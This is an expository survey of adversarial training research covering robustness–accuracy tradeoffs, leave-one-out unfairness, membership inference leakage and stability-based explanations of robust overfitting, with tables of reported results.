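In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) study a conflict that arises even when the best classifier is both accurate and robust. A small regression problem shows how this can happen.

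Suppose there are three features and the correct answer is always x₁ + x₂, so the true weights are (1, 1, 0). The training set has one example, (1, 0, 0), with answer 1. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training picks the smallest, which is also (1, 0, 0).

Now suppose an attacker can add (−1, 1, 1) to any input. The correct answer doesn't change, because −1 + 1 = 0, so the true weights are perfectly robust. Robust training must also fit the altered example (0, 1, 1) with answer 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (1, 0.5, 0.5).

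Which fit is better depends on how much each feature varies in practice. Suppose x₂ and x₃ are independent, with mean zero and variances of 1 and 9. The standard weights leave out the contribution of x₂, which gives a mean squared error of 1. The robust weights are closer to the true ones, but they place some weight on x₃, which varies a lot and should have none. Their error is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 9 = 2.5, so adding a correctly labelled example has made predictions on unaltered inputs worse.

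Robust self-training repairs this with unlabelled inputs, in two steps:

1. Train a standard model on the labelled examples.
2. Use its predictions as labels for the unlabelled inputs, then train robustly on both sets together.

In the regression problem, the second step has to fit both the original and the altered example while staying close to the standard model's predictions on typical inputs. Because x₃ varies so much, putting weight on it changes those predictions a lot, and the best compromise is the weights (1, 0.9, 0.1). The error falls to 0.1, well below either earlier model's, and the attacker's change still does not affect the answer. This works even though the standard model's predictions were wrong because they did not use x₂, since the unlabelled inputs supplied the missing information about how the features vary.

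*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) found that, in a synthetic task, the accuracy gap between standard and robust models shrank as the training set grew, and that robust self-training removed most of it. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues used real images, with labels for only 8,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They trained on the rest without labels, along with another 500,000 unlabelled images, and achieved about the same robust accuracy as the best fully supervised method of the time.

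Robust self-training seems to need the unlabelled inputs. When Yang and colleagues ran a version of it on CIFAR-10's labelled images alone, it reached 83.9% clean and 41.8% robust accuracy, no better overall than ordinary adversarial training.

The effect of extra data also helps to choose between the explanations, because the conflict in the Tsipras task remains however much data a developer has, while the conflict in the regression problem comes from having too little. The RobustBench pair compared earlier favours the second explanation for CIFAR-10. The robust network, trained with extra synthetic images, was only 2.34 points behind the standard one, although the standard one may not have been trained on those images.

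But the loss of clean accuracy does not shrink steadily as data are added. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when the training set was very small, especially on MNIST, and lowered it on the full set. With few examples, the altered images work as extra training data. With more examples, a standard model learns weakly predictive features that the robust model cannot use. Most of the loss on CIFAR-10 is probably avoidable, but nobody has shown that all of it is.

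### Excessive invariance

A robust model can also resist changes that it should respond to. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examines small changes that alter the correct label but not the model's answer. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and robust models still classify it as a 3. Researchers usually measure robust accuracy on the assumption that no change within the budget affects the true label, so they would count that answer as correct.

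To find such changes automatically, Tramèr's group took a test image and searched for the most similar training image from another class, allowing small shifts and rotations. They then changed the test image to look as much like that training image as the budget allowed, and asked people to label the result. They also made some of the altered images by hand. The table shows the share of altered images that people labelled as a different digit.

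| ℓ∞ budget on MNIST | Automated changes | Changes made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One model was proven to keep its original, correct answer on 87% of test images under any change up to 0.4. When images were altered within that limit, the model agreed with people on only 60% of those altered automatically and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was valid, but in many of these cases the original answer was no longer correct.

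Distances between classes in a dataset can make a perturbation budget look safer than it is. The closest MNIST training images from different classes are 0.737 apart, so an accurate classifier that is robust up to 0.368 should exist for that dataset. Yet at a budget of 0.3, people already changed their answer for about a fifth of the altered images. Those images lie between the examples in the dataset, where the measured distances give no information about the correct label.

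No single budget is right for every image, because the alteration needed to change an image's meaning can be much larger for some images than for others. A distance measure that always matched human judgement would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task.

The experiments used MNIST because it was the only image task on which models resisted large changes. The budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is far smaller. Even so, MNIST models trained with budgets below 0.1 were more vulnerable than standard models to alterations that change an image's correct label. A developer choosing a budget should have people label some images altered as far as the budget allows, and lower the budget if their labels change.

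### Recent methods

Two recent methods try to reduce the conflict without extra data. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents RAAT, which varies the strength of the training attack between images. A network classifies some training images correctly, but an attack can change the network's answer with a tenth of the usual budget. RAAT is based on the finding that weakening the attack on these images during training hardly affected the network's final robustness, and that a suitable reduction improved its clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on the other images reduced robustness considerably.

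RAAT therefore applies weaker attacks to images near the decision boundary. It also makes two randomly modified copies of each image, attacks both and blends them into one image. Training then pushes the network's output on the blended image towards its outputs on the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions.

RAAT's gains are small. It reached 82.76% clean accuracy and 51.65% robust accuracy under AutoAttack when added to an existing method on an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network, compared with 82.27% and 50.75% for the best comparable method from 2025. On CIFAR-100, both measures improved by about half a point. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still about 11 points below the 93.8% of Yang's standard network, so most of the conflict remains.

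RAAT's claim to the best trade-off also depends on how its developers rank methods. They use the average of clean and robust accuracy, which is the accuracy a model would have if attackers altered half of its inputs. In the same comparison, a 2021 method that combines knowledge distillation with weight averaging has 84.06% clean and 49.82% robust accuracy. RAAT has the higher average, but the 2021 method makes fewer errors unless attackers alter more than about 42% of inputs.

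*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes Generalist, a method that trains two networks with the same architecture, one on unaltered images and the other on attacked ones. A third set of weights is a running average of theirs. After an initial period, training regularly copies this average back into both networks to keep them from drifting too far apart. The developer deploys only the averaged network, so each prediction needs one network rather than the two that MixedNUTS runs. The table compares Generalist with ordinary adversarial training, using AutoAttack at 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

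| Dataset and network | Adversarial training, clean / robust | Generalist, clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 84.32% / 44.37% | 89.09% / 46.07% |
| CIFAR-10, 32 layers, wide | 87.32% / 46.11% | 91.03% / 52.91% |
| CIFAR-100, 32 layers, wide | 57.74% / 25.64% | 66.66% / 26.86% |
| ImageNet, 50 layers | 64.02% / 34.96% | 65.48% / 35.88% |
| ImageNet, 50 layers, wide | 68.46% / 38.14% | 68.92% / 39.60% |

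Clean and robust accuracy both improve in every row, but unevenly. On the CIFAR datasets, clean accuracy rises by 3.7 to 8.9 points, while robust accuracy rises by 6.8 points for the wide CIFAR-10 network and by less than 2 points for the other two. On ImageNet, neither measure rises by more than 1.5 points. The CIFAR-10 gains are probably due partly to a weak baseline. In the RAAT comparison, a similar 18-layer network reached 83.50% clean and 49.89% robust accuracy with only adversarial training and weight averaging. Compared with that result, Generalist's clean accuracy is 5.6 points higher and its robust accuracy is 3.8 points lower.

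Generalist still does better than TRADES with a lower β. With β = 0.2, Zhang's 18-layer network had 89.56% clean accuracy and 37.71% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. Generalist had nearly the same clean accuracy, 89.09%, but 50.01% robust accuracy under an attack with the same number of steps. This is a large improvement, although the two networks' training differed in other ways.

Some developers have claimed that adding "dummy" classes to a classifier removes the trade-off. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested a leading defence of this kind with an attack suited to its design. They measured a robust accuracy of 29.52% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 58.61% under AutoAttack. RAAT and Generalist produce classifiers without dummy classes, so AutoAttack is less likely to overstate their robustness by this much.

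## Testing how much predictions depend on single training examples

A model's clean or robust accuracy does not show whether it would have given a person the same answer if its training data had been slightly different. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan applicant, but would have approved her if one unrelated customer's record had been left out of its training data. Nothing about the applicant explains the difference. *Leave-one-out Unfairness* (Black and Fredrikson, 2021) argues that such a decision is unfair because it is arbitrary, and measures how often this happens and whether adversarial training makes it more common.

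### Leave-one-out unfairness

Leave-one-out unfairness (LUF) is the worst-case chance that a person's prediction changes when the developer removes one training example and trains again. For a training procedure h, a training set S and a person x, it is

LUF(h, S, x) = max over i and k of | Pr[h_S(x) = k] − Pr[h_S∖i(x) = k] |

Here h_S is the model trained on the full set, h_S∖i is the model trained without example i, and k is a possible prediction. The probabilities reflect random choices during training, such as the starting weights. If 90% of models trained with example i approve an applicant, 60% of those trained without it approve her, and no other removal has a larger effect, her LUF is 0.3. Without randomness in training, her LUF is 1 if removing at least one of the examples on its own changes her prediction, and 0 otherwise. The average LUF is then the share of people whose prediction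 depends on some single example.

LUF doesn't measure whether predictions are correct, so a wrong prediction that never changes has an LUF of zero. It also doesn't measure arbitrariness that comes from randomness in training. If half of all training runs produce a model that approves an applicant, no matter which record is removed, her LUF is zero even though the decision depends on chance.

An older measure, leave-one-out stability, is the average change in loss on a training example when that example is removed. It can entirely miss effects on other people. Black and Fredrikson construct a three-point case where removing a point never changes the error on that point but does change the prediction for another. Leave-one-out stability is perfect in this case, even though every point has an LUF of 1.

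### Running the test

Black and Fredrikson's test works as follows.

1. Fix the random seeds, the starting weights and any hardware operations that vary between runs, so that training twice on the same data gives the same model.
2. Train a baseline model on the full training set and record its prediction for every person in the dataset.
3. Remove one randomly chosen training example, train again from the same starting weights, and record the predictions again.
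4. Put the example back and repeat with another, for 100 examples in all.
5. Count the people whose prediction differed from the baseline at least once, and divide by the number of people.

To compare a robust model with a standard one, the developer runs the test on both, removing the same training examples each time. The full definition requires retraining once for every training example, so 100 removals give only a lower limit on the share of people affected.

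Fixing the random seed may not be enough to isolate the effect of removing one training example. Training usually shuffles the examples into batches, and shuffling a list that is one item shorter can change the order of all the others. A developer can avoid this by keeping the example in the list and giving it zero weight in the loss.

The count in step 5 includes the 100 people whose records the developer removes, and in a small dataset they noticeably raise the total. On German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan applicants, the standard network classified every training example correctly but only 75% of test examples. About 25 of the 100 removed people would therefore get a different prediction because the network had memorized their labels. They make up 2.5% of the dataset, compared with roughly 7% affected in total. Counting only people outside the training set would avoid this problem.

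### Results for standard and robust networks

Black and Fredrikson compared standard and robust networks on four datasets. German Credit concerns creditworthiness, Adult contains US census records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000, Seizure contains recordings of brain activity, and Fashion-MNIST contains small images of clothing in ten classes. The networks were small. Those for Adult, for example, had a single hidden layer of 200 units. The robust networks were trained with either PGD adversarial training or TRADES.

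| Dataset | Training examples | Clean accuracy, standard / PGD / TRADES | Share affected, standard | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 800 | 75.0% / 74.0% / 74.5% | about 7% | nearly tripled |
| Adult | about 15,000 | 84.2% / 82.3% / 83.2% | about 10% | about 25% with PGD |
| Seizure | 7,950 | 97.4% / 97.7% / 96.7% | about 4% | no increase with PGD, an increase with TRADES |
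| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 | 91.1% / 78.8% / 90.2% | 6% to 8% | roughly doubled |

The paper's introduction reports that up to five times as many people are affected, but the overall shares in its results are better summarized as a twofold to threefold increase. A fivefold increase would bring the share to 35% on German Credit and 50% on Adult, but the vertical axes of the plots for these datasets end at 30%. The axes for Seizure and Fashion-MNIST are also too short for a fivefold increase. The plots break the results down by the baseline model's confidence, so the fivefold figure might apply only to people above some confidence level.

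The gap between training and test accuracy, a common sign that a model has memorized its data, did not predict these results. The PGD network on Adult had a gap of almost zero, yet about a quarter of its predictions depended on some single record. The standard network had a gap of 3.4 points, but a much smaller share of its predictions depended on any one record.

Looking only at low-confidence predictions would also miss some of the affected people. On most of the datasets, the standard network had made its predictions for a substantial share of them with more than 90% confidence. In one case from the Adult dataset, a standard network predicted with 87% confidence that a self-employed 51-year-old woman with a degree earned more than $50,000. When the network was retrained without a 39-year-old man who worked in the service industry and had left school after 11th grade, it predicted the opposite.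 Removing him changed 603 predictions, about 2% of the dataset. Since 100 removals together affected only about 10%, the same people's predictions probably changed repeatedly.

Randomized smoothing changed the affected share by less than one percentage point on most datasets. Robustness to input changes therefore does not by itself make predictions more dependent on single records. But Black and Fredrikson smoothed networks that were already trained. Networks trained with noise before smoothing, as in Mohapatra and colleagues' experiments, could behave differently.

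### Differences in training that could explain the increase

Adversarial training may not be the only cause of the increase, because the robust networks were also trained with smaller batches. The appendix of *Leave-one-out Unfairness* lists batch sizes of 32 for standard training and 4 for adversarial training on German Credit, and 128 and 32 on Adult. Smaller batches mean more weight updates in each pass through the data, which gives a small initial difference more chances to grow.

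The effect was larger where batch sizes differed more. German Credit had eight times as many updates and the largest relative increase, while Adult had four times as many and an increase of about two and a half times. On Seizure, every network used batches of 128, and PGD training did not increase the affected share. Batch size cannot explain the whole effect, because TRADES did increase the share there. Still, a developer repeating the test should use the same batch size for both models.

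The perturbation budgets were also large. On German Credit, the attacker could move every feature by a full standard deviation at once. Black and Fredrikson set each budget close to the smallest distance between examples of different classes, ignoring a few closer pairs. Yang and colleagues' proof that accuracy and robustness are compatible requires a budget of no more than half that distance. With a larger budget, the attacker can move two examples with different labels to the same point, where no network can classify both correctly. One training record could then change which label the network predicts there. The effect might be smaller at the budgets typically used for images.

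Black and Fredrikson found that in standard networks, changing only the random seed altered about as many predictions as removing records did. The seed altered more predictions on German Credit and Fashion-MNIST and fewer on Adult and Seizure. If adversarially trained networks also vary more between seeds, the doubling would reflect sensitivity to any disturbance in training rather than a special dependence on individual records. The decision is equally arbitrary for the applicant in both cases, but averaging over several seeds would help with general instability and do much less about real dependence on a record.

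### A geometric conjecture

Black and Fredrikson suggest a geometric reason for the increase. A deep network's decision boundary can bend sharply to accommodate a single training example. Adversarial training requires the same prediction everywhere within the budget around that example, so the boundary has to go around a whole region instead of a single point. Removing the example removes that requirement, so predictions for any people whose data fall in the region can change. Smoothing a trained network adds no such requirement, so it leaves large boundary shifts in place but probably doesn't add to them.

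This explanation is a conjecture and doesn't account for the whole effect. The people affected often have little in common with the removed person, as in the Adult example, so their records are unlikely to lie in the region around that person's record. To show that distant changes can happen, Black and Fredrikson trained a standard network on 100 random points in two dimensions with random labels. Removing one point hardly moved the boundary nearby but shifted it noticeably elsewhere. They did not repeat this with adversarial training. If the conjecture is right, the share of people affected should grow with the perturbation budget, which a developer could check by running the test at several budgets.

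### Differential privacy as a limit on dependence

Differential privacy guarantees that no single record has much influence on what a training procedure produces. A procedure satisfies it with parameters α and τ (usually written ε and δ) if adding or removing one record can raise the probability of any outcome from q to at most e^α × q + τ. A particular prediction for a particular person is one such outcome, so the guarantee also limits leave-one-out unfairness:

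LUF ≤ e^α − 1 + τ

With α = 0.1 and a negligible τ, removing a single training example can change the probability of any prediction by at most 10.5 percentage points. The bound reaches 100 percentage points at α = 0.69 and gives no information above that value.

A tighter bound follows from applying the guarantee to the opposite outcome as well, meaning any other prediction. If p and q are the probabilities of a prediction with and without the record, and τ is zero, then p ≤ e^α × q and 1 − q ≤ e^α × (1 − p). The largest difference these conditions allow is

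p − q = (e^α − 1) / (e^α + 1)

This gives 5% for α = 0.1 and 46% for α = 1, so a decision can depend heavily on one record even under a guarantee that seems strict.

A model can also have no leave-one-out unfairness without being differentially private. For example, suppose two classes fill two circles of diameter d, with centres 3d apart. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new point the label of the closest training example. Points in the same circle are at most d apart and points in different circles are at least 2d apart, so the classifier is always right within the circles if it has at least one example from each. With two or more examples per circle, removing any one of them cannot change a prediction within the circles. But the removal can still move the boundary in the empty space between them, so someone who queries the classifier there could detect the missing record. Differential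 privacy rules this out, but leave-one-out unfairness does not count it because no real person's data lies in that space.

### Membership inference

A membership inference attack is an attempt to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training set. If the model predicts patients' health, for instance, membership may reveal that a person was treated at a certain hospital. A simple version of the attack classifies an example as a member if the model's confidence in the correct label is above some threshold. Half of the examples used to evaluate the attack are members, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

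Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested this attack on three datasets in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, and on all three it was more successful against adversarially trained models than against standard ones. They also devised a stronger version for robust models, which first alters the example adversarially and then checks the model's confidence. The table gives the accuracy of the better version for each model. The last column shows the accuracy of an even simpler rule, which guesses "member" whenever the robust model classifies the altered example correctly. This rule's accuracy is 50% plus half the difference between the model's robust accuracy on training examples and its robust accuracy on test examples.

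| Dataset | Attack on standard model | Attack on PGD-trained model | Simple rule on PGD-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 55.85% | 68.83% | 60.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 57.12% | 64.49% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.43% | 75.67% | 74.7% |

Song and colleagues define the attacker's advantage as twice the difference between the attack's accuracy and 50%. On CIFAR-10, the advantage rose from 14.86% to 51.34%. The simple rule does almost as well there because the PGD-trained network had 96.08% robust accuracy on training images and 46.61% on test images. With TRADES, the gap between training and test accuracy was smaller, and the attack's accuracy was 67.08%.

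A robust model should therefore leak less if its robust accuracy falls less between training and test images. Croce and colleagues found that leakage among the CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench largely followed the gap between training and test accuracy and did not correlate strongly with robust accuracy. Some robust models leaked less than the standard model. Many later methods stop training early to avoid robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on training images while it falls on test images. Stopping early narrows the gap, so it probably also reduces leakage. Much of the extra leakage that Song's group measured thus seems avoidable.

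In *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, He, Fu and colleagues (2020) derive a differential privacy guarantee for adversarial training. The guarantee weakens as adversarial training increases the largest weight gradients relative to standard training. They argue that training on worst-case examples makes the model rely more on a small part of the training set. However, the guarantee is only an upper limit on what a model may reveal about its training data, so a weaker guarantee does not prove that the model reveals more.

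A model's predictions can depend on single records even when it leaks little about them. Membership inference uses the model's response to an example to guess whether that example was in the training data, whereas leave-one-out unfairness also counts the example's effect on predictions for everyone else. On Adult, the PGD network's clean accuracy was practically the same on training and test examples, so guessing membership from whether its answers were correct would be no better than chance. Yet removing single records affected a quarter of the predictions.

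### Larger models and equally accurate alternatives

The networks in the 2021 experiments were far smaller than today's leading robust models, and the experiments do not show clearly how dependence on single examples changes with network size. A deeper network raised the share of affected predictions on Adult by nearly 10 percentage points. A shallower network had a lower share than the main network on German Credit but a higher share on Seizure. Standard networks had similar shares on Fashion-MNIST and German Credit, so more training data did not obviously reduce dependence, but the 100 removals covered only one in 600 training examples on Fashion-MNIST, compared with one in eight on German Credit.

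Black and Fredrikson found the greatest dependence in a network that judges whether two photographs show the same person. Fifty removals affected about 77% of its predictions. Part of this effect came from random photo pairs that differed between training runs, but with fixed pairs and only 25 removals, about 69% of predictions were still affected. They did not train a robust version of this network.

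Song and colleagues report that the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, a wide residual network, is more sensitive to its training data than its standard counterpart. They define sensitivity as the change in the prediction for an example when the network is trained without that example. This gives some indirect support for the claim beyond small networks, but it does not measure how many predictions for other people change.

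The full test is difficult for large models because it requires so much computation. An update with ten-step PGD takes about eleven times as much computation as a standard update, so a baseline and 100 retrainings would take as much as about 1,100 standard training runs. Testing the standard model would add another 101. With 20 removals, the total for both models falls to about 250 standard runs. The affected shares will also be lower with fewer removals, so they are comparable only with results from the same number. For models trained on synthetic images, if the image generator learned from the original data, a complete test would also require retraining the generator without the removed example.

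The models in such a test usually have nearly the same accuracy, even when they disagree about individuals. In an initial test of the face-matching network, changing one photograph in the training data produced networks that disagreed on 12% of predictions, while accuracy changed by less than 2%. Researchers call a collection of almost equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Accuracy limits how much two of these models can disagree, because at least one must be wrong wherever they differ. Two models that are each 95% accurate can disagree on at most 10% of cases, and two that are each 85% accurate can disagree on up to 30%. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, so it raises this limit. That explains little of the increase on Adult, where accuracy fell by only about two points.

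Having several equally accurate models can also be useful. If an attack defeats the deployed model, the developer can switch to another without retraining, as Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. They tested this with small decision trees on COMPAS, a dataset about repeat offending. A more diverse set of trees was more accurate under attack, but it also let someone who saw all the trees reconstruct the training data more accurately. A developer who keeps alternative models should therefore avoid releasing them all.

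Disagreement between models can also identify decisions that need human review. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026) combines two signs of an unreliable prediction: a narrow margin in the models' combined vote, and large variation in their outputs under small changes to the input. The experiments used transformers, including fine-tuned large language models, so equally accurate models can disagree even when they are large. Checking several models instead of one greatly reduced the risk of wrong predictions going unreviewed, and moderately increased the number of cases sent to a person.

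A developer who has run the removal test already has the models needed for this kind of check. The developer can have a person review any case on which the retrained models disagree, even if the deployed model is very confident. But Banerjee and colleagues caution that models can all agree and be wrong, so the developer should also have someone review a sample of unanimous decisions.

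## Why adversarial training amplifies small changes in the training set

The removal test measures how much predictions depend on single training examples. The most developed explanation of why adversarial training would increase that dependence comes from work on robust overfitting, the fall in robust test accuracy late in training that early stopping is meant to avoid. Theorists attribute robust overfitting to the way adversarial training can magnify a small difference between two training runs.

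### Robust overfitting

Standard networks rarely get worse on test data when they train for longer, so developers usually train them for as long as they can. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training this long harms robust networks. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD and cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust test accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. The same happened on other datasets.

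| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Best robust test accuracy during training | Robust test accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Street-number photographs, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The size of the ImageNet drop is uncertain because accuracy there still varied widely over the last five passes. With ℓ2 budgets, the drop on the three smaller datasets was only 1.2 to 5.7 points.

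TRADES also overfits: when Rice's group ran it to the end of training, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 55.9% to 49.4%. The 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues reported for TRADES came from an earlier point in training. Ordinary PGD training, stopped at its best point, reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack. Much of the apparent advantage of TRADES therefore came from stopping training early.

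Having too many parameters does not explain robust overfitting. Wider networks had higher robust accuracy both at their best point in training and at the end, but at every width, accuracy was clearly lower at the end than at its best.

### Uniform stability

A training procedure A has uniform stability s if replacing any one training example changes the expected loss on any input by at most s:

E[h(A(S), z)] − E[h(A(S′), z)] ≤ s

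This must hold for every example z and every pair of training sets S and S′ that differ in one example. A(S) is the model trained on S, h is the loss, and E averages over the random choices made during training. In adversarial training, h is the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause.

Uniform stability limits the generalization gap, which is the expected loss on new examples minus the expected loss on training examples. Suppose a model is trained twice, and the second time one training example is replaced with z, a new example from the same source. The first model's expected loss on z equals the expected loss on new examples because it was trained without z, while the second model's equals the expected training loss because z is now a training example like the rest. The generalization gap is therefore the expected difference between the two models' losses on z, which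 cannot exceed s.

By the same reasoning, a gap between training and test accuracy is evidence that predictions depend on single examples. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Yang's group, this gap, measured on clean images, was much larger after adversarial training than after standard training. If the training and test images come from the same distribution and these networks are typical, swapping an image into the training set raises the chance of classifying that image correctly by about 6 points in standard training and 16 in adversarial training. These figures cover only an example's effect on its own prediction, not the effects on other people that the leave-one-out experiments found.

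### How two training runs separate

*Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) compares two training runs on sets of n examples that differ in only one example. Both runs use stochastic gradient descent, start from the same weights and make the same random choices. Each update draws an example and subtracts the gradient of its loss, multiplied by a step size α, from the weights.

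Hardt, Recht and Singer had analysed standard training this way in 2016. They assumed that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and smooth (its gradient changes gradually as the weights change). They also assumed that the gradient's length never exceeds a constant L. Two cases are possible at each update:

1. With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs draw the same example. If the step size is small enough, the update cannot move them further apart. For the loss θ²/2, for instance, the gradient is θ, so the update multiplies the distance between the runs by 1 − α.
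2. With probability 1/n, they draw the example that differs. Each run moves by at most αL, so the distance between them grows by at most 2αL.

The expected distance therefore grows by at most 2αL/n per update. Since the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the generalization gap is at most 2L²/n times the sum of the step sizes, a bound that shrinks with more data.

In adversarial training, the worst perturbation can jump when the weights change slightly. Take a single weight w, an input x = 0.5 and the loss −wx. To raise the loss, an attacker who can change x by up to ε lowers x if w is positive and raises x if w is negative, so the perturbation changes sign when w crosses zero. The worst-case loss is −wx + ε|w|.

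Suppose one run has reached w = 0.001 and the other w = −0.001, and both draw this example with a step size of 0.1. In standard training, the update adds 0.05 to both weights, which stay 0.002 apart. In adversarial training with ε = 8/255, the two attacks point in opposite directions. The first weight rises to 0.0479 and the second to 0.0521, so the distance between them more than doubles, to 0.0043.

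To limit the size of such jumps in general, let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of the two runs, and z₁ and z₂ the worst-case versions of the same example for each. The difference between the two gradients has two parts. Changing the weights from θ₁ to θ₂ while keeping the input fixed changes the gradient by at most L_θ times the distance between them. Changing the input from z₁ to z₂ then changes it by at most L_z times the distance between the inputs. Both inputs lie within ε of the original example, so they are at most 2ε apart, and the second part is at most

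η = 2L_z ε

This part does not shrink as the weights get closer together. Xiao and colleagues call such a loss η-approximately smooth. If it is also convex and the step size is small enough, they prove that an update on the same example can increase the distance between the runs by at most αη. The expected increase per update is then at most

(1 − 1/n) × αη + (1/n) × 2αL ≤ α(η + 2L/n)

Adding this up over all updates and multiplying by L gives the bound:

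generalization gap ≤ L(η + 2L/n) × (sum of the step sizes)

When ε = 0, η is zero and the bound is the same as for standard training. For simplicity, the derivation assumes the runs can separate from the first update, although they are identical until they draw the differing example. Once they have drawn it, any update can drive them further apart.

The term αη does not depend on what first separated the runs, so a rounding error could start the same drift as a replaced example. If this mechanism operates in real networks, adversarial training would make them sensitive to any disturbance in training.

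### The size of the added term

Suppose L and L_z are both 1, the training set has 50,000 examples and the step sizes add up to 10. The term from standard training is 2 × 10 / 50,000, or 0.0004. With ε = 8/255, η is 0.063, and the term added by adversarial training is about 0.63. Doubling the training set halves the first term to 0.0002 and leaves the second unchanged.

These constants are only illustrative. L and L_z are worst-case values over all weights and inputs, and they could be far from 1 in a real network. Longer training also makes the bound very loose. With a step size of 0.01 and batches of 128 images, 200 passes through CIFAR-10 take about 78,000 updates. The step sizes then add up to about 780, which makes the added term about 49, compared with a cross-entropy loss of 2.3 for a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability.

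Xiao and colleagues derive a similar bound without assuming convexity, provided that the step sizes shrink during training. This bound also has a term that more data do not reduce. They also show that, for convex losses, weak attacks during training increase the added term, because the inputs used in the two runs may then be further from the true worst case. But the term can at most triple, which is too little to explain why networks trained with a single-step attack had no resistance to PGD in experiments by Mądry's group.

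### Evidence for the explanation and its limits

A larger upper bound for adversarial training does not prove it is less stable than standard training, because the true gap could be far below both bounds. The comparison also assumes that the standard loss is smooth. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and have a kink at zero, so their standard loss is not smooth either. Xiao and colleagues respond that the loss of very large networks is close to smooth.

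They also prove a lower bound by constructing a loss and two training sets for which the runs must end far apart. Every example in one set has the same loss, which is flat at the starting weights, so training on that set never moves the weights. The other set contains one odd example, which pushes many weights slightly past the edge of the flat region. Each update on the ordinary examples then pushes a different weight back by about αη. After T of these updates, about T weights have each moved by αη, so the one odd example has indirectly left the runs about αη√T apart.

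This proves that approximate smoothness alone cannot guarantee more stability than that. But the result applies to one artificial loss. It also measures the distance between weights rather than the generalization gap, and two networks with very different weights can make the same predictions.

Experiments agree with the bound about the effect of the perturbation budget. Xiao and colleagues trained networks at a fixed learning rate with budgets from 2/255 to 10/255, and robust test accuracy fell faster at larger budgets. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) reports that on four datasets the gap between robust training and test accuracy grew with the budget and was already large at 2/255. However, these results also fit the simpler explanation that learning to resist larger changes requires more data.

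The bound does not explain when robust overfitting starts. In their main experiments, Xiao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for the first 100 passes, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. About 95% of the total step size comes before the first cut in the learning rate, so the bound grows very little afterwards. Yet robust test accuracy rises during that first phase and starts to fall only after the cut. Early in training, the network may improve fast enough to offset a growing gap between training and test performance, but the bound does not explain the later decline. Rice's group also found robust overfitting with smoother learning-rate schedules.

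### Other bounds

Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020) analysed convex losses that need not be smooth, and Xing, Song and Cheng (2021) applied their bound to adversarial training. Wang and colleagues compare that bound with the one from 2022 and with their own. The table gives all three bounds, without constant factors, for T updates with a fixed step size α.

| Analysis | Part that more data do not reduce | Part that shrinks with more data |
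|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues, 2021 | αL²√T | αL²T / n |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2022 | ηαLT | αL²T / n |
| Wang and colleagues, 2024 | ηαLT | (ασLT + αη^0.5 L^1.5 T + L√(αrT)) / n |

The 2021 bound does not include the perturbation budget ε, so it stays large even as ε approaches zero and adversarial training becomes standard training. The 2022 bound corrects this, but it grows in proportion to the number of updates T instead of √T, so the 2021 bound is smaller in long training runs. With L and L_z equal to 1, the two bounds cross after about 250 updates at ε = 8/255 and about 4,000 at ε = 2/255.

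Both bounds hold for convex losses, so the smaller one applies. It grows in proportion to T at first and to √T later, and the switch comes sooner at larger budgets. This could explain why robust test accuracy in Xiao and colleagues' experiments fell roughly in proportion to T at small budgets and to √T at large ones, a pattern they do not explain. The match is only suggestive, because their networks' losses were not convex.

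Farnia and Ozdaglar (2021) derived a bound without the added term by assuming that each example has a single worst perturbation, which changes smoothly with the weights. Real networks do not satisfy this assumption, but the result supports the view that jumps in the attack cause the problem.

The 2024 analysis replaces the worst case over all training sets with an average over sets drawn from the data distribution. Its bound depends on how much gradients vary between examples (σ) and on how far the robust loss at the starting weights exceeds its lowest possible value (r). This suggests starting adversarial training from weights that already have a low robust loss. But the term with the perturbation budget is the same as in the 2022 analysis, and the most detailed results cover only one pass through the data, whereas robust overfitting appeared after about 100 passes.

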